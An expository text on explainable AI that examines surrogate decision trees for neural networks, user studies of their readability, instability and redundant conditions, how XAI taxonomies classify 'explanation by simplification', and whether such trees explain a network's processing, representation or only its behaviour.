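Researchers often skip the tests with users that Páez asks for. He cites a 2021 survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

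Bastani and colleagues tested their trees on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered five questions about a 31-node tree for the diabetes forest, and matching questions about a rule list for the same forest. One question was which group of patients a programme to help smokers quit should target. Although the tree was much larger than the list, the students answered more accurately with the tree, and the difference was statistically significant.

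Students had trouble with the rule list because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the reader has to keep those in mind. One question required them to see that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, compared with 91% on the corresponding question about the tree. For the pole-balancing program, the students did about equally well with a 15-node tree and a set of rules.

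People without technical training may find even a tiny decision tree hard to understand. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 such people about four tasks, including estimating a house price and identifying a bird. They showed participants cards with 12 forms of explanation and asked them to choose and rank the most useful. The decision tree had only two features and two layers, but some participants found it confusing, and one thought it contained too much information.

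Others liked the tree, especially for telling similar birds apart. One participant called it "the most logical one" but would not have used it to explain a decision to family. Many looked only for the branch that applied to their own case, so Jin and colleagues suggest highlighting that branch and hiding the deeper ones until the reader asks for them.

More seriously, some participants mistook the written rules for instructions that people had given the AI. A reader who makes the same mistake with a surrogate will think the network follows the rules, when the rules only approximate the network's answers.

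The two studies differ in method as well as in participants. Bastani and colleagues counted correct answers, while Jin and colleagues collected opinions about mock-up cards, whose contents did not come from a working model. Both studies examined how people read an explanation. A student who answers every question about a tree correctly has understood the tree, but whether the student also understands the forest depends on how well the tree matches it.

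### Conditions a path does not need

A reader can follow a path correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a lender's tree approves anyone who has a high income and low debt, and also anyone who owns a home and has a permanent job. An applicant with a high income, high debt, a home and a permanent job might get this path:

```
Income is high → debt is high → owns a home → has a permanent job → approve
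```

Only the last two conditions matter. The applicant would have received approval regardless of income or debt, but the path makes high debt look like a reason.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use a formula of this kind to prove that even a tree with no unneeded nodes can have unneeded conditions in its paths. As the formula grows, a path can include every feature even though two are still enough. They also examined trees that two programs had learned from public data sets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's contained at least one unneeded condition. These trees were not surrogates, but a surrogate tree has paths of the same kind.

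A program can easily correct this fault by dropping a condition whenever the remaining ones still rule out every path to a different answer. For the trees in Izza and colleagues' experiments, this took well under a second on average.

But shortening a path can produce more than one reason. An applicant with a high income, low debt, a home and a permanent job satisfies both halves of the lender's rule, and either half is enough for approval. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) found that a tree's answer for one picture of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 different minimal sets of sufficient conditions, some with little in common.

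Audemard and colleagues suggest reporting the conditions that occur in every set, which a program can find quickly. This works when the sets all share at least one condition. It would report nothing for the applicant who satisfies both halves of the lender's rule, because the two halves have no condition in common.

Shortening a rule from a surrogate tree can also change its fidelity to the network. The shortened rule "owns a home and has a permanent job" covers more applicants than the original four-condition path, including some who end at other leaves. The network may agree with the tree less often about those applicants, so the analyst has to measure the shortened rule's fidelity separately.

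### Different trees from the same model

The explanation also depends on which tree the program produces. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes forest, using new random samples each time, and compared them in pairs. They counted two nodes as equal only if both were in the same position and tested the same feature at the same threshold. With 2,000 samples, 52% of the nodes were equal on average, compared with 22% for born-again trees.

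A hospital that repeated the extraction would therefore find a different test at nearly half the nodes. The forest had not changed, so it is hard to see how each tree could mirror its computation. The measure exaggerates the differences somewhat, because two trees can test age and cholesterol in opposite orders and still give every patient the same result. But where the trees test different features, a patient could get different reasons from each.

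With 20,000 samples, the overlap rose to 67% for the extracted trees and to 25% for born-again trees. This fits the convergence theorem, but the exact greedy tree that the extracted trees approach depends on the splitting rule and the fitted input distribution as well as the forest. A different rule could also produce a stable tree, with different tests.

An analyst can extract several trees, focus on the patterns that recur, and test those on the model itself. The suspicious pattern in the diabetes study recurred when Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a second forest, trained on patients from another healthcare provider. The new tree contained a similar group of diagnoses that lowered the predicted risk, this time beginning with chest pain.

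## How XAI taxonomies classify simplification

Surrogate trees are one of many ways to explain a network. Others include scores for how much each feature matters, heat maps that mark the important parts of an image, and typical examples from the training data. Researchers publish hundreds of papers a year on such methods. A taxonomy sorts the methods into groups so that people can compare them and choose one. Søgaard (2021) adds in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* that taxonomies can reveal gaps. If all the methods in one group have a useful property and none in another group do, researchers can ask whether this is unavoidable or whether someone could design a method in the second group that has it.

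Surrogate trees have proved awkward to place, partly because of the name "explanation by simplification".

### The taxonomy of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues sorted about 400 publications. They first separate transparent models from post-hoc explanation. They then separate post-hoc methods that work with any model (model-agnostic) from those designed for one kind of model (model-specific). Simplification appears on both sides of this second division:

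```
Explainability
├── transparent models: linear models, decision trees, rule learners ...
└── post-hoc explanation
    ├── model-agnostic
    │   ├── simplification (LIME, rule extraction)
    │   ├── feature relevance
    │   ├── local explanation (LIME again)
    │   └── visual explanation
    └── model-specific
        ├── tree ensembles, support vector machines
        └── neural networks
            ├── multi-layer: simplification (DeepRED, mimic learning),
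            │                feature relevance ...
            └── convolutional, recurrent ...
```

A decision tree can therefore fall into several categories. A tree that a lender trains directly on its records is a transparent model. A tree produced by a black-box method such as TREPAN belongs under model-agnostic simplification, while one produced by DeepRED, which needs the values of the hidden units, belongs under simplification for multi-layer networks. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also include a tree paired with a network among "hybrid" methods, which combine transparent and opaque models.

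Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put DeepRED in the same category as Interpretable Mimic Learning, which distils a network into gradient-boosted trees, a set of decision trees whose outputs are added together. This placement is odd because distillation generally uses only a model's outputs, so it could copy other kinds of model too. The surrogate is also a tree ensemble, and they class tree ensembles as too opaque to understand without post-hoc explanation, so their category includes surrogates that may themselves need explaining.

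They list simplification among the usual methods for multi-layer networks, but not for recurrent networks or for convolutional networks, which mostly process images. Simplification becomes harder as the number of layers grows, they note, so researchers have turned increasingly to feature relevance. (Their second taxonomy, for deep learning only, follows Gilpin and colleagues in separating explanations of a network's processing from explanations of its representations.)

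### Four ways to build a taxonomy

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) covers eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and identifies four approaches to classifying XAI methods. A surrogate tree has a different place in each.

| Approach | Basis for grouping | Example categories | Place of a surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | How the method gets information from the model | altering inputs, using the model's structure | depends on how the analyst built the tree |
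| Result | What the method produces | feature importance, surrogate models, examples | surrogate models |
| Conceptual | Several separate questions | before or after training, any model or one kind, whole model or one prediction | one answer to each question |
| Mixed | A combination of these | simplification, feature relevance, visual, local | simplification |

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the mixed approach. Speith recommends it to newcomers because the papers that follow it cover so many methods, but he warns that their diagrams are misleading. The diagrams put four categories on one level, which implies that the categories are equally important and that no method can belong to two. The categories can overlap because they describe different things, such as how much of the model an explanation covers ("local") or what the reader sees ("visual"). LIME fits all four, since it builds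 a simpler model for one prediction, uses it to score the features, and can display the result as a highlighted image.

### The dispute over the name

Speith objects that "explanation by simplification" sounds like a change to the original model. Some methods do change it, for example by replacing one kind of layer with another that is easier to interpret. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put these in a separate category, architecture modification. Friedman and colleagues' simplified Transformers were also altered versions of the original networks. TREPAN, by contrast, leaves the network unchanged and builds a second model.

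Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' wording supports this objection. They define explanation by simplification as building a new system, but elsewhere in the survey they suggest judging a "model simplification" by how far it reduces the model's own parameter count. That measure would suit a network with some connections removed, but not a separate tree.

Speith also points out that a surrogate is a result that many procedures can produce. TREPAN and DeepRED both produce one, but an auditor without the network's weights can use only TREPAN. The term "simplification" doesn't reflect this difference, and Speith considers it too general to be useful in practice. "Surrogate model" is no more specific about the procedure, but it does make clear that there is a second model.

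The variety of names also makes experts seem to disagree about LIME more than they do. Speith compared how Angelov and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, McDermid and colleagues, Samek and Müller, and Vilone and Longo classify it:

| Taxonomy | Label for LIME |
|---|---|
| Angelov and colleagues (2021) | surrogate model |
| Belle and Papantonis (2021) | explanation by simplification |
| McDermid and colleagues (2021) | feature importance (perturbation-based) |
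| Samek and Müller (2019) | explaining with surrogates |
| Vilone and Longo (2021) | mixed output format |

Three of these labels name the same category. "Feature importance" is compatible with them, because LIME's surrogate is a weighted sum whose weights serve as importance scores, and "mixed" describes only the format of the output. Speith found a real contradiction, which better names would not resolve, in the classification of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, two methods that score the features of a network's input. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based, while Samek and Müller do roughly the reverse.

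### A tree in Speith's taxonomy

Speith proposes describing each method on several separate dimensions, many of which allow more than one answer. He gives LIME two results, for example, a surrogate model and feature relevance. He does not place TREPAN or DeepRED, but their positions follow from how they work:

| Dimension | TREPAN | DeepRED | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | post-hoc | post-hoc | post-hoc |
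| Applicability | any model | neural networks | any model |
| Scope | global | global | local |
| Functioning | perturbations | using the model's structure | perturbations |
| Result | surrogate model | surrogate model | surrogate model, feature relevance |
| Output format | model or rules | rules | mixed |

Taxonomies also classify methods by the type of problem, such as classification, and the type of input data. An auditor without access to the network's weights can rule out DeepRED based on its applicability, and anyone who wants an overview of the whole network can rule out LIME based on its scope.

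Speith's term "perturbations" describes TREPAN only loosely, because it refers to methods that change an input slightly and observe the effect, while TREPAN draws new inputs from a model of the data. For the simplest surrogate tree, an ordinary tree-learning program fits the tree to the network's outputs on the training data, without altering any inputs. This method also doesn't use the network's structure, modify its architecture or combine other explanations, so it fits none of Speith's ways of functioning.

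Speith suggests that taxonomies could add fidelity as a dimension, and expects model-specific methods to score better on it because they use the model's internals. But fidelity depends on the particular surrogate and inputs, so a single fidelity rating for a method such as TREPAN would mean little.

### Søgaard's alternative

Søgaard examined ten taxonomies and found that every one was redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. For example, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) divide methods into gradient-based, perturbation-based and simplification-based, and classify LIME as simplification-based. LIME perturbs inputs to build its simpler model, so it also fits the perturbation-based group. Methods that track a language model's attention don't fit any of the three groups. Four of the six methods that appeared in more than one taxonomy had conflicting labels, including LIME, which most taxonomies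 classify as local but Das and colleagues (2020) classify as both local and global.

Søgaard's own taxonomy has two dimensions. One separates local from global methods, but with an unusual definition: a method is global if it fits parameters to a sample of inputs by minimising some objective, and local if it does not. For a surrogate $g$ of a network $f$, the fitting step is

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g}\sum_{x\in S}\ell\bigl(g(x),f(x)\bigr)$$

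where $S$ is the sample and $\ell$ measures the mismatch on one input. The other dimension is direction. Forward methods run inputs through the network in the usual way and use the values in its hidden or output layers. Backward methods pass gradients or relevance scores from the output back towards the inputs.

Søgaard classes distillation as global and forward, and a TREPAN tree belongs in the same group. So does DeepRED, because it fits trees to hidden values from a forward pass. The group also includes probing classifiers, small models trained on a hidden layer to find out what information it holds. Unlike Speith's dimensions, Søgaard's two therefore do not separate TREPAN from DeepRED.

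In return, Søgaard can draw conclusions about whole groups of methods. For example, a global method learns from a sample, so it may fail to match the network, and learning theory limits its expected error only on inputs from the same distribution as the sample. This is consistent with Friedman and colleagues' finding that fidelity fell on unfamiliar data.

Søgaard also concludes that local methods cannot be unfaithful, because they only read quantities off the network. This may be true of a gradient, but it is not true of LIME, which he classes as local because it can explain a single case without a representative sample. LIME fits a surrogate using the kind of step the formula describes, and the fit can be poor. So either LIME is global under Søgaard's definition, or some local methods can be unfaithful.

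Aytekin's method converts a network exactly into a decision tree by calculating the tree from the network's weights, without fitting it to a sample. The method is therefore local under Søgaard's definition, although the tree covers every possible input.

### When overlapping categories do harm

Speith wants taxonomies to be useful, and he accepts overlapping categories as long as the designers acknowledge the overlap. He criticises the mixed taxonomies for often failing to do so and names Minh and colleagues as an exception. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues deserve some of the same credit, because they state that LIME belongs under both simplification and local explanation, and that several methods can go in different branches depending on how one looks at them.

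This defence is convincing for people looking up a method, because they can find it under either category. Overlap is more harmful when someone counts methods or generalises about a category. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues report similar numbers of model-agnostic papers on simplification and on feature relevance, but LIME and its variants could count towards either total. Søgaard wants to prove results about entire groups, so he has good reason to insist that the groups not overlap.

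Taxonomies that classify methods along separate dimensions largely avoid forcing a choice between overlapping categories. In Speith's taxonomy, "local" and "surrogate model" belong to different dimensions, so a method can be classified as both.

### Taxonomies of 2025 and 2026

Work on rule extraction still uses the old name. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (2025), a literature review, keeps "model simplification" as a category and focuses on it because it is closely connected to extracting symbolic rules. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) uses a similar term, "simplification techniques", for both local and global methods.

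Other recent work prefers the term "surrogate". *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), which cites Speith on misleading names, calls LIME a local surrogate and Bastani and colleagues' trees global surrogates. It lists global surrogates separately for traditional models and for deep learning, and puts DeepRED and ANN-DT under deep learning, although ANN-DT needs only inputs and outputs and so isn't limited to deep learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers more than 250 papers, finds no consensus on a taxonomy for its field and treats surrogates as one way of explaining a system from the outside. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) includes trees and rules used as surrogates but excludes those that make the predictions themselves.

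Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber (2025), in *Approaching Principles of XAI*, split the old category in two. "Model extraction" is the method, and "surrogate model" is the format of the result. This fills the gap in Speith's taxonomy, because an ordinary tree fitted to a network's answers now has a method of its own, separate from perturbation. They also add the goal of an explanation and its intended readers, which Speith leaves out. They place Bastani and colleagues' tree as follows:

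| Dimension | Bastani and colleagues' tree |
|---|---|
| Goal | extracting knowledge |
| Target group | developers |
| Integration stage | post-hoc |
| Applicability | model-agnostic |
| Methodology | model extraction |
| Scope | global |
| Result modality | model computation |
| Result format | surrogate model |
| Presentation format | visual or textual |

The label "model computation" fits this tree only loosely. Ronge and colleagues use it for explanations that focus on a model's inner computations, but this tree is derived from inputs and outputs alone. They acknowledge that the original model may work differently from the tree.

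In some XAI taxonomies, "simplification" refers only to a principle that every XAI method has to follow. A global explanation leaves out the details of individual cases, and a local one leaves out the rest of the model. Simplification in this sense therefore cannot distinguish surrogate trees from other explanations.

Some recent taxonomies have no separate category for surrogates. *From Features to Actions* (2026) sorts post-hoc methods by whether they work with features, concepts or internal mechanisms. It classes LIME as a feature-based method, although it describes LIME as fitting local surrogate models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) names four common families of post-hoc methods: feature attribution, gradient-based visualisation, examples and counterfactuals. It may omit surrogates mainly because pathologists work largely with images, for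 which small trees are poorly suited.

The technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, divides post-hoc methods only into local and global, and uses neither "surrogate" nor "simplification" as a heading. A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines thirty terms and also leaves out both words. It does define "behavioural accuracy", which is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. This is close to fidelity.

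The draft also allows an explanation to contain a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a "justification", which is sufficient for choosing the decision but assumes nothing about which causes affected it. When a surrogate tree and a network agree, the path through the tree could count as a justification, and therefore as an explanation, even if the network reached its answer in another way.

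## Explaining processing or explaining representation

Gilpin and colleagues sort explanation methods by the question they answer about the network, and they compare each question with one a programmer might ask about an ordinary program. Most taxonomies sort methods by how they work or what they produce, so they do not specify what a surrogate tree describes.

### Traces and data structures

An explanation of a network's processing shows why a certain input leads to a certain output. Gilpin and colleagues compare this to explaining a program's execution trace, the record of the steps the program takes as it runs. An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains, which they compare to explaining a program's data structures, the forms in which it stores information. In a lender's network, the fact that an applicant's high debt outweighed a good income helps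 explain the processing. Finding a hidden unit that responds only to applicants with steady earnings helps explain the network's representations.

Explanations of processing and explanations of representation deal with a network's size in different ways. Nobody can follow all the operations that ResNet performs on one picture. To explain its processing, a researcher can build a simpler model that behaves similarly, or mark the part of the input that matters most to the answer. To explain its representations, a researcher can study what a whole layer, a single unit, or a vector (a direction that combines several units) contains. This is more manageable because all the operations pass through only about 100 layers, each with 64 to 2,048 channels of information per pixel.

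Using a layer's output for a different task can show what information the layer contains. Gilpin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a simple classifier received the output of an internal layer from a network trained to recognise objects. The classifier could tell bird species apart better than the best specialised systems of the time, so the layer must have contained detailed information about the birds.

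A separate category covers explanation-producing systems, which are networks whose designers made them easier to explain from the start.

| Category | Methods that Gilpin and colleagues include |
|---|---|
| Processing | linear surrogates, decision trees, rule extraction, salience maps |
| Representation | studies of layers, single units and vectors |
| Explanation-producing systems | attention networks, disentangled representations, generated explanations |

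This scheme places decision trees under processing, with DeepRED and ANN-DT as the examples, but trees also appear under explanation-producing systems. Some networks learn disentangled representations, in which each unit stands for one meaningful property, such as the presence of a wheel. Gilpin and colleagues note that researchers can build decision trees on such units to clarify the network's reasoning. A tree's tests can refer to an applicant's debt or to a hidden unit, so the tree format alone does not determine what is being explained.

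The processing category also has an awkward definition. Gilpin and colleagues say its methods emulate the network's processing to provide some justification for its answers, while being "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes". A programmer would expect an execution trace to represent what the program did. The definition fits TREPAN, which doesn't use the network's internals, but it fits a salience map less well if the map is computed from the network's gradients.

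### Two works that share a category

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use these categories in their taxonomy for deep learning, which they compare with their general taxonomy of XAI. As an example, they cite two works, only by their bibliography numbers, 82 and 144. They place both under explanation by simplification for multi-layer networks in the general taxonomy. In the deep-learning taxonomy, one explains processing with decision trees and the other explains representation through the role of vectors.

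Number 82, a 2012 paper by Augasta and Kathirvalavakumar, introduced RxREN. DeepRED uses RxREN's technique for removing unneeded inputs, but RxREN is also a complete rule-extraction method. It finds the inputs the network needs, works out the ranges of values in which they matter for each class, and turns those ranges into if-then rules that refer only to inputs and outputs.

Number 144 is a 2017 paper by Kim and colleagues on testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The analyst chooses a concept, such as stripes, and collects some pictures that show it and some that don't. The network processes all of them while the analyst records the values in one hidden layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups by those values, and the direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept's vector, $v_C$. To find out whether the concept affects an answer, the analyst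 calculates

$$S_C(x)=\nabla h\bigl(a(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C$$

where $a(x)$ contains the layer's values for input $x$, and $h$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score for one class. The result is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which this happens.

Suppose a lender wants to know how its network treats seasonal workers, but its records don't identify them. An analyst finds some by hand and obtains the concept vector (0.6, 0.8) in a layer with two neurons. For one applicant, the approval score rises by 1 per unit increase in the first neuron's value and falls by 2 per unit increase in the second's. The score's rate of change along the vector is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.0, so looking more like a seasonal worker would count against this applicant. If this rate is positive for 10 of 100 approved applicants,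 the TCAV score is 0.1.

It makes sense to separate RxREN and TCAV, because RxREN describes when the network gives each answer, while TCAV tests whether a hidden layer contains a concept that people recognise. TCAV's last step goes beyond representation, though, because it measures how the concept affects the output.

However, the example is weak evidence that simplification covers two kinds of explanation, because TCAV does not simplify the network. Its linear classifier learns to recognise seasonal workers from human-labelled examples. It does not imitate the network's decisions and cannot predict whether an applicant will get a loan. TCAV therefore does not meet Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition of explanation by simplification.

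Their diagram of the general taxonomy puts TCAV under explanation by example, which contradicts the text. The journal version, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and Del Ser (2020), repeats the claim in the text. The same passage also places a paper on salience maps by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman under feature relevance for convolutional networks, but the diagram puts it under visual explanation.

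RxREN is also loosely placed. It produces rules, and the general taxonomy classes it as a rule-based method, but the deep-learning taxonomy lists it under decision trees. This may be because Gilpin and colleagues mention it when they describe DeepRED's trees, although they also discuss it as a rule-extraction method. Craven's thesis on TREPAN, which builds trees, is listed under rule extraction. These misplacements do not affect the main division, since both groups belong to processing.

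A better test would compare surrogate trees with one another. The deep-learning taxonomy is not enough for this comparison because it omits several trees that the general taxonomy lists under simplification, including Frosst and Hinton's soft tree, the trees from tree regularization, and TreeView.

### Access to the network

In 1995, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a taxonomy of rule extraction that includes a scale for how much of the network the analyst can see. Two of its levels are pedagogical extraction, which uses only inputs and outputs, and decompositional extraction, which works from individual hidden units. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, defines the third level, eclectic extraction, as examining the hidden units but extracting rules that link inputs to outputs directly.

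Andrews and colleagues called this dimension translucency. They rated portability separately, according to whether a method needs a particular kind of network or training.

Experts place DeepRED at different points on the scale. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call it decompositional. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call it eclectic, their term for any method that needs some of the network's intermediate values but not its full architecture. DeepRED is decompositional under El Mekkaoui and colleagues' definitions, because it describes conditions on individual hidden units and then merges the descriptions.

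Whichever label is right, the scale measures access to the network, which does not determine whether an explanation is about processing or representation. DeepRED uses every hidden layer, but its final rules contain only inputs such as income and debt. An analyst with full access can explain either processing or representation, while one with only black-box access cannot explain representation, because they cannot check what the hidden units represent.

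Schwalbe and Finzel, who drew on more than 70 surveys, classify a method's access to the network separately from its "object of explanation". The object can be the model's processing ("How does the model work?"), its inner representation ("How does the model see the world?"), its development during training, its uncertainty, or the data. They class TREPAN and DeepRED as explaining processing, because both describe the model's decision boundary, and TCAV as explaining inner representation.

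They also classify the type of output separately, and "rule-based" is one of the types. A decision tree can therefore be called rule-based whether it explains processing or representation.

### Testing four kinds of tree

The table applies three questions to the main kinds of surrogate tree.

| Kind of tree | What does the analyst use? | What do the nodes refer to? | What does the tree explain? |
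|---|---|---|---|
| Query-based (TREPAN, Bastani and colleagues) | inputs and outputs | input features | which answers the network gives to which inputs |
| Soft tree (Frosst and Hinton) | inputs, output probabilities and true labels | weighted sums of inputs | how the tree itself makes predictions, and roughly which answers the network gives |
| DeepRED | inputs, outputs and hidden values | hidden units at first, input features after merging | what the hidden units respond to, then how inputs lead to answers |
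| Trees over hidden features (TreeView, Mouton and Davel) | hidden values and outputs | hidden units or groups of them | how the answer depends on information in the hidden layers |

A soft tree's filters don't explain the network's representations, because Frosst and Hinton's training method uses only the network's outputs. The filters are easy to misread because each node does the same calculation as a hidden unit, and its filter can look like something the network has learned. The filter that separates 3s from 8s shows how the tree tells them apart, but the network may do it differently. If the tree replaces the network, as Frosst and Hinton intended, it comes closer to an explanation-producing system.

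DeepRED explains both representation and processing, but at different stages. An intermediate rule, such as the one in the CRED example that describes the applicants for whom hidden unit 2 exceeds 0.5, explains representation. Merging then removes the hidden units and leaves rules that lead directly from an applicant's features to approval, which explain processing. An analyst who wants to know what the hidden units represent therefore needs to keep the intermediate rules, which DeepRED treats as a step towards the final ones.

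Trees built on hidden features stop before that merging. Their tests show which hidden features separate the answers, but the reader also needs an explanation of each unit, such as Mouton and Davel's average images.

Thiagarajan and colleagues say they aim to explain the network's representation space, and they contrast TreeView with surrogates that explain individual predictions. However, TreeView's display shows how one input leads to one class, by ruling out the other classes in turn. The tree tests which cluster an input belongs to within each group of hidden units, but for a new input, random forests predict those clusters from the original features, not from the network's hidden values. The display can therefore show a cluster that the hidden values would not have produced. Thiagarajan and colleagues report the accuracy of the network and the tree, but not how often the forests predict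 the right cluster.

Neural-backed decision trees, which Schwalbe and Finzel class as rule-based, use the network's representations directly. Each leaf is a class, and its vector consists of the weights connecting the last hidden layer to that class. Each higher node stands for a broader category, such as animals, and its vector is the average of the vectors below it. At each step, the tree takes the branch whose vector best matches the last hidden layer's values for the image.

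Such a tree can still disagree with the network. Suppose the network's output layer has no biases and scores a picture at 1.1 for "cat", −0.9 for "dog" and 0.3 for "truck". The network predicts "cat". The tree first compares "truck" with a category that contains cats and dogs. The category's vector is the average of the two class vectors, so its score is the average of 1.1 and −0.9, which is 0.1. This is lower than 0.3, so the tree predicts "truck", although both models use the same hidden values.

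Some surrogates explain representation and processing separately. Schwalbe and Finzel describe CA-ILP, a method by Rabold and colleagues for image classifiers. It trains small models to detect named concepts in the network's intermediate outputs, then learns logical rules that predict the classifier's answer from those concepts. The small models explain representation and the rules explain processing, so an analyst can check each part on its own.

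Explanation by simplification therefore covers both processing and representation, but RxREN and TCAV are a poor pair of examples. DeepRED's intermediate rules and the trees over hidden features are better examples because they come from methods that build simpler models of a network.

### Explaining behavior

A query-based tree is built only from the network's inputs and outputs, so it can describe only the network's behavior and arguably explains neither processing nor representation. El Mekkaoui and colleagues similarly write that pedagogical methods target the function the network has learned, and that the resulting rules describe the behavior of its output.

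Two programs can sort a list of names by different methods, one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring names and the other by splitting the list in half and merging the sorted halves. Both give the same output for every list, but their execution traces have little in common. Someone who can only run the programs and see the results will describe both in the same way. A query-based tree is more like that description than like an execution trace.

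The best argument that a decision tree explains a network's processing is that Gilpin and colleagues define such explanations by a question as well as by comparison with a program trace. Their question, "Why does this input lead to that output?", can mean "Which features of the input made the difference?" A tree can answer that if it still matches the network when those features change. Gilpin and colleagues also call an explanation more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behavior in more situations, and a faithful tree does this without describing any internal steps.

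This reply justifies keeping query-based trees under processing, but only if methods in that category need not trace the network's computation. A separate category for behavior would be clearer, but it would also have to include LIME and the salience maps made by covering parts of an image and recording how the answer changes, since both use only inputs and outputs. Gradient-based salience maps would stay under processing, so the new category would split up salience methods that produce very similar pictures.

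Among surrogate trees, the exact conversion of a ReLU network comes closest to a real trace of the network's processing, because its paths record which hidden units were on. Removing redundant tests or merging branches loses some of this record, although the tree's outputs stay the same.

A fitted tree might happen to follow the same steps as the network, but the analyst would need evidence of internal fidelity from the hidden units to establish that it does.

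### Choosing a debugging tool

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues think the distinction is useful because it can help an engineer choose a method that suits the fault, much as a programmer chooses between inspecting a trace and inspecting the stored data.

Suppose seasonal workers with savings would repay their loans and those without would not, but a lender's network refuses many who have savings. The network has no feature for savings, though it could partly infer them from other records. Either its hidden layers never distinguish the two groups, or they do and later layers give the difference too little weight. A query-based tree could show the same refusals in both cases, so it would reveal the error without showing which of these caused it.

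An engineer with access to the hidden layers could train a small classifier to predict from their values whether a seasonal worker has savings. If the classifier fails at every layer, the network may need better inputs or more examples of such workers, although a simple classifier can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network does not necessarily use it. The engineer should then examine whether and how the later layers use it, for example by changing the hidden values along the relevant direction and observing the output.

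An outside auditor with only black-box access cannot do any of this. The auditor can still show that the lender treats seasonal workers badly, which may be enough to require a correction, but the lender's own engineers will have to find the cause.

### Choosing an evaluation

The label also affects how to check an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues suggest different tests for each category:

| Category | Suggested tests |
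|---|---|
| Processing | agreement with the original model, performance on a substitute task |
| Representation | performance on a substitute task, ability to reveal a known bias |
| Explanation-producing systems | human judgement, ability to reveal a known bias |

A substitute task measures something other than the model's decisions. For a salience map, researchers can cover each part of an image in turn and check whether the map marks the parts that change the output most when covered. For a hidden unit, they can measure how well it detects a known concept.

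Fidelity is a suitable test for a query-based tree because the analyst can compare the tree's predictions with the network's. A concept vector makes no such predictions, so it needs another test. Gilpin and colleagues describe one that used pictures with a class name written across them. Researchers trained several versions of a network, varying how often the written name was correct, and separately determined which versions relied on it. A sound method should find that the concept of the written name strongly affects those versions and has little effect on the others.

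In their table, they do not suggest this kind of test for explanations of processing, but it would be valuable there too, since some of Lakkaraju and Bastani's surrogates hid a model's bias despite high fidelity. An analyst could train a network with a known bias, build a tree from it in the usual way, and see whether the tree reveals the bias.

Evaluating a tree over hidden features means checking whether the tree agrees with the network and whether its hidden features mean what their labels suggest. A tree could agree with the network perfectly and still label a unit "steady earnings" when the unit responds to age. Gilpin and colleagues found far fewer methods for explaining representation than for the other two categories, and they suspect the main reason is that evaluation is difficult.

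When an explanation-producing system gives an unreasonable explanation, the fault may be in its reasoning or only in its account of that reasoning. A soft tree that makes its own predictions largely avoids this ambiguity, because its explanation, the path with the highest probability, is part of the calculation. But if the tree only describes a network, a strange rule may come from either model.

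The label also matters to the people who receive explanations. Gilpin and colleagues consider it fundamentally unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limitations. A lender that presents a query-based tree as the network's reasoning comes close to doing this, even if the tree's fidelity is high. It would be more honest for the lender to use Rudin's term and call the tree a summary of predictions.

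### Replacement models

The same question has come up for language models. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method that replaces part of a language model to build a more readable "replacement model". They trained a component to reproduce the outputs of the model's multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks of ordinary hidden units between its attention layers, using features of which only a few are active at a time. People can often interpret these features, so they help to explain representation. For a single prompt, the researchers then draw a graph of how the features affect one another and the output, which is meant to explain processing. Their largest replacement model chose the same next word or word fragment as the original in only about half of cases, so for the graph they add correction terms that make the output match exactly on that prompt.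 The two models may still work differently, because the component was trained to reproduce outputs and could do so by other steps. The researchers acknowledge this and test their graphs by changing features inside the original model to see whether the predicted effects follow. The first version took the model's attention patterns as given, and a follow-up later in 2025 began to explain them through interactions between features.
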